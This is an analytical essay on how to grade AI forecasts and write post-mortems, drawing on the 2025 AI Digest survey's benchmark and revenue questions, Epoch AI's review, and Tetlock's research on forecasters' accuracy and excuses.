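One way to judge the reasoning is to check whether the forecaster used the important information that was available. This is difficult because graders decide what was important after they know the answer, and they also have to decide how hard the forecaster should have looked. The survey's organisers told respondents that the best score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, was 35%. OpenAI's o1 model had scored 45% in a US government test, but the organisers didn't know this while the survey was running, so it would be harsh to blame respondents for missing it.

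A second test is whether the forecast started from a sensible base rate, meaning how often or how fast similar things had happened before. On RE-Bench, the machine-learning problems, the outcome was 1.13, and Epoch AI reports that respondents who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to rely more on past rates of improvement. But it was often unclear which data they had used, and different trend lines gave different answers. On FrontierMath, for example, the best score on the maths problems rose from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3, less than two months after the benchmark came out. A trend fitted the week before the announcement would have been very different from one fitted the week after.

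The grader can also check whether the number follows from the argument. Some RE-Bench forecasts were above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculated as the highest possible score by averaging the estimated limits for the seven tasks. Epoch AI suspects that these respondents hadn't considered the limit. But *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains that the limits were rough estimates of what people could achieve in a week, and the survey put the maximum without a time limit at around 2.0. A forecast of 1.9 was therefore very bold but not impossible.

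This check for coherence catches careless forecasts, but it can be unfair to people who forecast well and explain themselves badly. It also misses false premises, because someone can multiply the wrong revenue figure by a growth rate and still get the arithmetic right.

The most informative test is often to split the argument into premises and check each one. Epoch AI's review does this for its author's own forecast. In May 2025 he expected the best FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were undergraduate level, half graduate level and a quarter research level, so a model that could solve most of the graduate problems might score close to 75%. The best score turned out to be 40.7%.

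He now thinks he made two mistakes. He assumed that problems that are harder for people are also harder for AI, but the difficulty levels didn't very cleanly separate the problems models could solve from those they couldn't, partly because a model can sometimes guess the answer from an informal argument. He also read too much into the sudden jump from o3. Knowing these mistakes is much more useful to him than knowing only that his forecast was too high, because he can avoid using the difficulty levels in the same way again.

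Checking a forecast's premises against what happened has the same weakness as checking the forecast itself. A premise can be reasonable but turn out false, or turn out true by luck. The errors in two false premises can also cancel out and produce an accurate forecast. The grader still has to judge whether the forecaster had good reason to believe each premise, and hindsight can bias that judgment. But knowing which premise failed at least lets the grader focus on a specific claim.

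### The 2025 survey and its rationales

The AI Digest survey suits these tests because respondents could explain their forecasts. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after the organisers filtered the data. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. The respondents were therefore much better informed about AI than most people, and much more likely to expect fast progress.

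All questions were optional. On questions about quantities, respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

| Question | Starting figure in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later updated | 88% | 80.9% | 87% of 146 |
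| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% of 132 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% of 111 |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | under 0.5% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% of 111 |

About 77% of all the ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks, because the 906 ranges were tested against only seven outcomes. The result was worst for revenue, where many respondents guessed too low and gave ranges that excluded the true figure.

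The survey also asked about OpenAI's risk ratings, where Epoch AI could compare the rationales with OpenAI's written definitions. It had to infer more on the questions about revenue and benchmarks.

### Revenue

The revenue question was about annualised revenue at the end of 2025, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The median forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI later put the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth during 2025.

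| | Implied by the median forecast | Actual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at the end of 2024 | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | 1.36 |
| Growth during 2025 | 3.40 times | 4.75 times | 1.40 |
| Revenue at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.90 |

The errors in the starting figure and in growth are almost equal, and they multiply to give the whole error. Splitting the error in dollars works less well, because the split depends on which one the grader corrects first. The starting figure accounts for $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion shortfall if the grader corrects it first, and $8.1 billion if the grader corrects growth first.

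Epoch AI attributes the error more to the growth assumptions than to the starting figure. Many of the rationales seemed to assume that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the better starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the outcome. This is correct, but tripling the survey's own figure of $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, which is less than the median forecast. The typical respondent must have expected faster growth than the rationales suggest, or reached the number in another way.

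The two errors also differ in how much they reflect poor reasoning. The growth assumption was quite reasonable. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which matched the rise in OpenAI's annualised revenue from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to about $5.5 billion a year later. The three companies' combined revenue grew faster, by 4.75-fold.

The old starting figure was easier to spot. The survey showed the date of each number, so respondents could see that OpenAI's $3.6 billion was from August. It also gave the December 2023 figure, so they could work out that revenue had grown by a factor of 2.25 in eight months. Another four months of growth at that rate would bring it to $5.4 billion, very close to the figure later reported. A respondent could have made this correction without looking anything up.

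Another clue in the survey was OpenAI's projection that it would earn $11.6 billion over the whole of 2025. If its annualised revenue rose in a straight line from about $5.5 billion and averaged $11.6 billion, it would end the year at $17.7 billion, more than the median forecast for all three companies. Respondents may have had good reason to doubt a company's projection for itself, but anyone who accepted it should have given a higher number.

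This kind of criticism can easily go too far, because someone who knows the outcome will naturally choose the period whose trend fits it. Extending OpenAI's growth between December 2023 and August 2024 to the end of 2025 gives revenue of $18.2 billion. Doing the same with Anthropic's reported rise from $100 million to a projected $1 billion over fifteen months gives $6.3 billion. The total of $24.5 billion is much better than the median forecast, and it uses only numbers from the survey. But the survey also included a rise in OpenAI's revenue from $3.4 billion in June 2024 to $3.6 billion in August, and extending that trend gives only $5.7 billion for OpenAI.

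Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025. Of the 33 rationales Epoch AI found, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year, while 22 were too vague to tell. Eli Lifland pointed out that the mistake might not have mattered, since anyone who multiplied the survey's annualised figure by a growth rate would get the same answer either way.

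Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, had trouble reconstructing her own reasoning. She had forecast about $17 billion. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she misread the question, and that total revenue for 2025 was very close to her number. But she concluded that she "must have" multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, so the misreading wasn't to blame. She may be right, but she was inferring what she had done a year earlier, and a one-line note from December 2024 would have settled it.

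A grader should be even more careful about explaining the median. Respondents could reach about $16 billion in at least three ways, and each would call for different advice. One respondent could multiply $4.7 billion by 3.4. Another could treat OpenAI's $11.6 billion as its year-end figure and add a few billion for the other companies. A third could correctly forecast total revenue for the year but answer the wrong question.

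The median can also match nobody's argument if it falls between two groups, as it did on FrontierMath between the people who answered before o3 and those who answered after. Only about one in ten of the 317 people who answered the revenue question left a rationale, so the written arguments may not be typical.

### Cybench

Epoch AI read a few dozen rationales for Cybench and suggested two main reasons the median forecast was 20 points too low. Many respondents thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because skill at breaking into computers would attract scrutiny. Others called the tasks hard but didn't extrapolate from the existing trend.

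The argument about reporting had a weakness that was visible from the start. The question asked for the best score, so the argument held only if no company or outside tester published a high one. Anthropic then reported that its Opus 4.5 model had solved 32 of the 39 tasks it tested (82%).

The argument about difficulty may have been true, but it didn't lead to a number, because "hard" fits a score of 40% as well as one of 80%. The survey included the range of times professional teams had needed to solve the tasks for the first time, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. A respondent could have used this range to estimate how many of the 40 tasks AI would solve.

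The starting figure mattered here too. Respondents expected a rise of 27 points from 35%. The same rise from o1's 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. This assumes that respondents thought in terms of a rise, and those who pictured a plausible final score might not have changed their answer. So up to half of the error may come from the survey's incorrect starting figure, and it would be unfair to count that part against the respondents' reasoning.

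### SWE-bench Verified

The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Respondents mainly argued that the tasks suited reasoning models, that companies were working specifically to raise their scores, and that benchmark scores tend to climb quickly to their limit once they start rising. Epoch AI thinks all three arguments are broadly right and was slightly puzzled that the score didn't get closer to 90%. It concluded that this miss gives forecasters as a group little reason to change their views.

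Some forecasters started from a best score of about 72%, which OpenAI had reported for o3. Binksmith and colleagues didn't count that result, because o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem and the question was about a single attempt. By their rules, the best score in December 2024 was 62%, so these forecasters thought AI was closer to the limit than it was.

Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had kept scores near 80%. Other analyses suggested that 5% to 10% of the problems had errors, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the many models Epoch AI had tested.

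An OpenAI audit reopened the issue in February 2026. Of the 500 problems, it examined 138 that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found that about 82 of them (59.4%) had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. The most common fault was a test that rejected correct solutions because the code wasn't written in one particular way.

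Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If models can't solve any of them, the highest possible score is 83.6%. The actual score of 80.9% would then be nearly perfect, and the forecast of 88% would be impossible to reach. On this reading, respondents correctly predicted how good AI would become at the tasks but overestimated the highest score the test allowed. They had little reason to suspect this, since the survey described the problems as checked by human annotators.

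But 83.6% can't be a strict limit. If models have solved 87% of the problems between them, at most 65 remain unsolved, so they must have solved at least 17 of the 82 faulty ones. A model might solve a faulty problem by happening to write the code in the way the test requires, or because it saw the solution in its training data, which OpenAI found to be another problem with the benchmark. Both findings can therefore be correct, because faults can limit each model's score even when many models together have solved a larger share of the problems.

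OpenAI's audit makes Epoch AI's doubt about faulty problems look premature, but it doesn't prove that faulty problems caused the miss. Proving that would require checking which problems the best model failed in 2025 and how many of them were faulty. An independent audit would also be more convincing, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic, which often puts this benchmark first when it announces a new model.

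A verdict on a forecast's reasoning can thus change long after the question is settled, even if the outcome stays the same. Verdicts on forecasts about the next coding benchmark may change too. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it encouraged others to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later audited that one as well and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Because that estimate is public, a forecast of a score close to 100% on SWE-Bench Pro is now harder to defend.

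## Why failed forecasts are seldom examined

Later evidence, such as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, can correct the verdict on a forecast only if someone re-examines the forecast. A post-mortem is a written examination of why a forecast missed and what should change, done after the forecast is settled. The journalist Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent decades scoring experts' predictions, think post-mortems are rare. In a passage quoted in Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011), they write that most corporations and governments pay huge sums for forecasts but "spend little or nothing analyzing the accuracy" of them.

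Nobody seems to have counted how many published forecasts their authors revisit. The closest figure comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. In the fourth year, forecasters trained by the project could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used in explaining a forecast. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that they ticked "post-mortem analysis" on 88 of 6,714 explanations, or 1.3%, the fewest for any principle. But the explanations accompanied new forecasts, so someone could have studied an old miss carefully and had no reason to tick the box.

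To count how often forecasters publish post-mortems, a researcher would need to list forecasts as they were published and check, a year after each one settled, whether the author had explained the result. A grade alone wouldn't qualify. The State of AI Report grades all its predictions, but the label "miss" doesn't explain what went wrong. The count would also leave out private reviews, which a bank or an intelligence agency might write and never release. Without such a count, the claim that post-mortems are rare is a plausible guess. Readers of AI forecasts may even think post-mortems are common, because they see the ones that were published and aren't told when a forecast was never revisited.

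### Little demand for accuracy

Robin Hanson, an economist who works on prediction markets, argues in his Cato Unbound essay that people who pay for forecasts often want something other than accuracy. Pundits entertain their readers and give them someone impressive to quote. Academics earn credit for mastering difficult methods. Managers have to keep a project's supporters together, and if the project fails, a record of respected colleagues' doubts helps people looking for someone to blame. Managers may also prefer a deadline to look uncertain, since staff try harder when success seems possible but not assured.

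Hanson's evidence comes mostly from his own experience. When he tried to sell internal prediction markets to companies, the companies rarely disputed that the forecasts would be cheap and more accurate, but usually weren't interested. He adds that TV stations don't usually choose weather forecasters for their accuracy. A reporter told him that a large media firm in the Washington area had abandoned a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers didn't care.

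These are anecdotes, one of them second-hand, and a company may turn down a prediction market for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as the staff time it would take. A reply on Econlib (2011) points out that companies with better forecasts should drive out those with worse ones, so Hanson needs to explain why competition hasn't removed the bad forecasters. His account of managers suggests one answer. If vague deadlines make people work harder, a company might gain more from the effort than it loses from the bad forecast.

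John Cochrane, a finance economist, disputes that failed forecasts are seldom examined. In his 2011 Cato Unbound essay *In Defense of the Hedgehogs*, he writes that economic and financial forecasters routinely compare their forecasts with outcomes and improve as a result. He also thinks many of their misses concern events that nobody could have foreseen. A post-mortem of such a miss would find little to correct, which is a fair reason not to write one, but forecasters can't know which misses were unforeseeable without examining some of them.

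Demand has also grown since 2011. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* says prediction markets have made forecasting a multibillion-dollar industry. Traders lose money when they are wrong, so they care about accuracy. But a market price comes without a rationale, and a trader who works out why a bet failed has good reason to keep the lesson private. The growth of these markets therefore counts against Hanson's general claim without making public post-mortems more likely.

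### The cost of admitting a miss

A forecaster who reports a failed forecast may be telling readers about an error they hadn't noticed. If rivals say nothing about their own errors, the honest forecaster looks worst. This would change if readers treated silence as a sign of a bad record, but few readers keep track of what each forecaster predicted.

Hanson compares track records to punctuality. In some cultures people arrive on time because others remember who was late and think less of them. Good clocks alone didn't create the habit. He thinks track records likewise need an audience that respects them. He recommends public bets because the two sides have to define their disagreement and the payment leaves a clear record of who was right.

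Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, note that intelligence agencies take the blame for both false alarms and missed threats, even when the events may have been unpredictable. They argue that this encourages symbolic changes instead of real reform. For example, an agency attacked for missing a threat could protect itself by raising all its probabilities, even if the old ones were well calibrated.

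Some people admit their misses in public without obvious harm. Ajeya Cotra wrote openly about her poor revenue forecast for 2025, and Epoch AI's review includes a similar admission about its author's FrontierMath forecast. But Cotra came third overall in the survey, and a good record makes it much easier to discuss one bad answer. Admitting a miss probably does more harm to someone known for a single prediction that failed.

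### "Almost right" and "only the timing was off"

Some forecasters do look back at a failed forecast, but conclude that it wasn't really wrong. Tetlock asked experts to predict the outcome of political situations, including, in 1988, the future of the Soviet Union, and interviewed them again once the outcome was clear. *Experts reluctant to admit they were wrong*, a summary of this research, reports that experts who had been 80% confident were right only about half the time. One of the most common defences among those who were wrong was that the predicted event had almost happened.

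Tetlock (1998) found in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* that this defence was especially common among experts who liked simple explanations and had a strong "need for closure", a wish to reach firm conclusions quickly. Mellers, Stone and colleagues report in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that the same kind of expert tended to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way when this would have counted against their theories. These experts could therefore treat history as a matter of chance when their forecasts failed and as inevitable when it fitted their views.

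Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* covers a project that ran for almost 20 years. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that experts typically rated three possible outcomes by dividing ten points among them, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. According to a chapter summary by CXO Advisory, Tetlock also used Bayes' rule to check whether experts changed their beliefs as much as they should have after a failed forecast.

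Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory that gives an event a 20% chance, while the rival theory gives it 60%. If the event happens, the expert's confidence should fall to about 57% (from odds of 4 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1). An expert who only drops to 75% has made about a fifth of the required change. Experts can use the defences that Tetlock catalogued (a close call, bad luck, or being wrong about the timing) to justify not making the rest of it.

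Any of these defences can be true. Churchill insisted that the disastrous Gallipoli campaign in the First World War had almost worked, and some historians agree. Tetlock ended his 1998 paper by noting that people can judge a willingness to consider close calls in radically different ways. One reader may see it as open-mindedness and another as an excuse, so a grader needs some way to test it.

Forecasters can fairly claim to have been "almost right" if there is evidence that a small change would have reversed the outcome, and if they apply the same standard to their successes. Someone who predicted that a model would pass 90% on a benchmark was almost right if it scored 89.5%, but should also admit to having been almost wrong if it scored 90.5%.

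The defence that "only the timing was off" is reasonable if the forecaster had given later dates a substantial probability, or now commits to a new date. Without a new date, the forecaster can repeat the defence indefinitely. The pace multiplier used to grade *AI 2027* is a more rigorous version of this defence, because it measures how far events are behind the forecast and produces new dates that can also turn out to be wrong.

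A claim of bad luck is easiest to check against a forecaster's whole record. Someone who makes ten independent forecasts at 90% should expect one miss, so a single miss needs no explanation. If the probabilities were right, three or more misses would happen only 7% of the time. Even a good defence of a failed forecast should leave the score unchanged, because the defence affects only what the forecaster should learn from the failure.

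### Little time and few written reasons

Forecasters in tournaments have little reason to spend time on a question once its outcome is known. Schwarz and colleagues (2024) write in *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* that nearly all tournaments have at least 30 questions, because organisers need many answers to identify the best forecasters. Few people can spend ten hours on each question. Some top forecasters who explained their methods to a live audience said they had spent longer preparing the talk than they would on a typical question in a tournament with large prizes.

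Even in a Forecasting Research Institute project on whether advanced AI would bring ruin by 2100, participants spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, or less than an hour and a half per question. Schwarz and colleagues think an extra hour is usually best spent on a rough answer to another question or a quick update after some news. A post-mortem earns no points unless it improves later forecasts.

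The article comes from FutureSearch, which sells forecasts with explicit reasons, so the company has an interest in arguing that forecasters give too few of them. A lack of time in tournaments also can't explain why people who made one prominent prediction don't return to it. Organisers could address part of the problem with a prize for the best post-mortem after a tournament ends.

Failed forecasts are also hard to examine because forecasters often don't publish their reasons. In 2024, Good Judgment published an analysis of the origins of Covid-19 by 50 superforecasters. As Schwarz and colleagues point out, the analysis listed base rates, scientific evidence, geopolitical context and the views of intelligence agencies among the things the forecasters had used, but gave no details of any of them. If conclusive evidence emerged, readers couldn't tell which argument had misled the forecasters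 who were wrong. The rationales may exist in private, since Good Judgment and some other groups give them to clients. Epoch AI had only a few dozen rationales to work with when it looked for the cause of the Cybench miss.

Recording the reasons behind forecasts matters more for AI forecasters than for weather forecasters, because AI forecasters usually have too few resolved forecasts for anyone to find their errors from scores alone. Forecasts without recorded reasons can still be useful, as when people rely on weather forecasts without reading the meteorologist's notes.

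Long delays make failed forecasts harder to review. Mellers and colleagues note that people learn less when feedback is late, misleading or missing. Most questions from the 2022 tournament are still open, and by 2030 some participants will have forgotten why they answered as they did. It may also be unclear who should do the review, since one person writes the question, others forecast it and a platform hosts it. Even the simpler task of resolving questions can be neglected, as it was with the overdue AI questions on Metaculus. But many AI forecasts come due within a year and have a single author, so delay and divided responsibility explain only some of the missing reviews.

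### Steinhardt's review and some later ones

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, wrote an early post-mortem of AI forecasts. In 2021 he commissioned predictions through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Forecasters predicted the best score AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU, which the 2022 tournament also used. The others tested video recognition and how accurately AI recognizes images altered to fool it.

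Steinhardt graded the first set of forecasts in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). Overall, AI had improved much faster than the forecasters expected. The best score on MATH was 50.3%, and the results on both MATH and MMLU were far into the upper tails of the forecasts. Progress was slower than forecast only on the robustness benchmark. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were improving quickly and safety properties slowly, though one robustness benchmark is weak evidence about safety in general.

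He counted himself among those who had been wrong. He had expected slower progress than the forecasters had, though he thought he expected somewhat faster progress than the typical machine-learning researcher.

Readers then suggested possible causes. One of the forecasters explained that Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range people could enter. At the time, he had written in his notes, "Why is the max SD so low???" (SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread). He thought there was a 40% chance that removing the limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

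Another comment said that in 2021, as far as the commenter remembered, the only results on MATH came from GPT-2 and GPT-3. Nobody had yet published scores for models that wrote out their steps, or that produced many answers and chose the most common one. If that is right, a trend drawn through the existing scores left out methods that would soon matter. A forecaster could have allowed for unknown new methods by giving a wider range, though it would have been hard to say how much wider.

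Steinhardt also changed his own practice by registering forecasts for MATH and MMLU in July 2022. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he graded them alongside those from Hypermind, Metaculus and the 2022 tournament. Few other forecasters seem to have applied his lesson, though. The tournament was still running when he wrote the first review, and its participants went on to underestimate progress on both benchmarks. They may not have read the review, or they may have thought the jump in 2022 wouldn't be repeated.

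Like Steinhardt's review, Epoch AI's review and the AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027* dealt mostly with questions that had numerical answers, which left little room to argue about whether a forecast had missed. In each case, a named person or group took responsibility for the review. The reviewers also had a use for the results, because Steinhardt was about to make new forecasts and the AI Futures Project was revising its timelines.

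Forecasts can be graded without numbers. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten qualitative predictions about 2026, five months before they were due. In January, the author had predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After news that AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, the author thought this prediction had clearly failed, but on a closer look found the result more ambiguous. Because an apparent miss prompted the review, the bias from questions that settle early may have made the record look worse than it was.

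Forecasters who publish post-mortems probably keep better records and care more about accuracy than most, so others might not learn as much if required to write one.

### How to examine a miss

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster in January gives a 16% chance that the best score on a benchmark will reach 70% by the end of the year. The forecaster reasons that the best score is now 40% and that scores rise by an average of 20 points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points. At the end of the year, the best score is 78%.

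1. Restore the original record. The forecaster collects the exact question, the settlement rules, the probability, its date and the rationale, using saved copies instead of memory. If no rationale exists, the post-mortem should say so and not invent one.

2. Score the forecast. Its Brier score is 0.71 and its log score is 1.83, compared with 0.25 and 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. The forecaster also checks the calibration of other forecasts near 16%.

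3. Separate bad luck from wrong inputs and wrong models. The forecaster now discovers that the best score in January was really 48%. With that starting point and the same model, the chance of reaching 70% was 42%, so the wrong input lowered the forecast by 26 percentage points. The actual rise was 30 points, one standard deviation above the average. The model implies a rise at least that large in about one year in six, so it may still be sound. If the final score had been 93%, the rise would have been 45 points. The model gives that a chance of less than 1%, and the forecaster should then doubt the model.

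4. Ask what was knowable. If a laboratory had published the 48% score in December, a quick search would have found it. If the laboratory kept the score secret until March, the forecaster couldn't have used it.

5. Name one change. "Check for new results on the day of the forecast" is specific enough to follow. "Be bolder" isn't, and this miss gives little support for it anyway. The forecaster can test the change on earlier forecasts, including successful ones, to see how often it would have helped.

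6. Register the next forecast. The forecaster records the new probability and the one that the old method would have given. After a few dozen questions, comparing the two sets of scores will give some evidence of whether the change was an improvement.

It is best to choose which forecasts to examine before their outcomes are known, for instance by taking every fifth one. A well-calibrated forecaster who examines only the misses among forecasts made at 90%, and lowers the next forecasts each time, will become underconfident.

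### Do post-mortems improve accuracy?

No published experiment seems to have tested post-mortems on their own. The best related evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned forecasters to receive either no training or training designed to take no more than an hour. Chang and colleagues compared the two groups' Brier scores in each year.

| Year | Training | Improvement over untrained forecasters | Included post-mortems |
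|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probabilistic reasoning | 10% | No |
| 1 | Scenarios | 11% | No |
| 2 | Both combined | 12% | No |
| 3 | Expanded course | 6% | Yes |
| 4 | Expanded course, slightly revised | 7% | Yes |

The training helped every year, but it helped less after the project added post-mortems. This doesn't show that the post-mortems did harm, because in the third year the project also added lessons on politics and on choosing questions, switched to new software and recruited new people, and the forecasters faced new questions. The results measure the effect of the whole course, so they aren't evidence for or against any one part.

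The boxes that forecasters ticked don't show whether post-mortems help either. Forecasts with the post-mortem box ticked were by far the least accurate, with an average standardised Brier score of 1.04, compared with 0.37 where trained forecasters ticked no box. Chang and colleagues think this is because people usually conduct post-mortems after a bad forecast.

Forecasters may need more than the outcomes to improve. Those who had taken part in an earlier year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, although they had already received a season of scores. This isn't evidence that post-mortems work, but they might help because a score doesn't identify the mistake.

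Research on accountability examines how people perform when they know they will have to answer for their results (outcome accountability) or for how they reached them (process accountability). Tetlock and Mellers (2011) explain in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that accountability can improve calibration under some conditions. Many researchers had favoured judging the process, partly because in laboratory studies, people judged on results were more likely to stick with failing investments.

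In its fourth year, the Good Judgment Project tested this with 1,850 forecasters over ten months. It judged some on accuracy, some on process and some equally on both. Half of the process score measured effort, such as how many forecasts people made per question and how many links they included in their explanations. For the other half, forecasters in a separate group rated how useful the explanations were.

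| Judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast (0-to-2 scale) | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The forecasters judged only on process were the least accurate as a group, and the gap tended to be larger on later questions. The differences between individual forecasters were smaller. But people judged on process wrote the most persuasive explanations. When readers changed their forecasts after reading one, the new forecast was better 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation.

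This is a warning against replacing accuracy scores with marks for good reasoning, but the process score was a poor measure of reasoning quality because someone could earn a high mark for effort and helpfulness while relying on a false premise. The forecasters also saw about three questions settle each month, on average, so those judged on accuracy had many chances to learn from results. Someone whose AI forecasts all come due in December has far fewer, so examining the reasoning may be more useful to them than it was in the tournament, provided that the post-mortem also reports the score.
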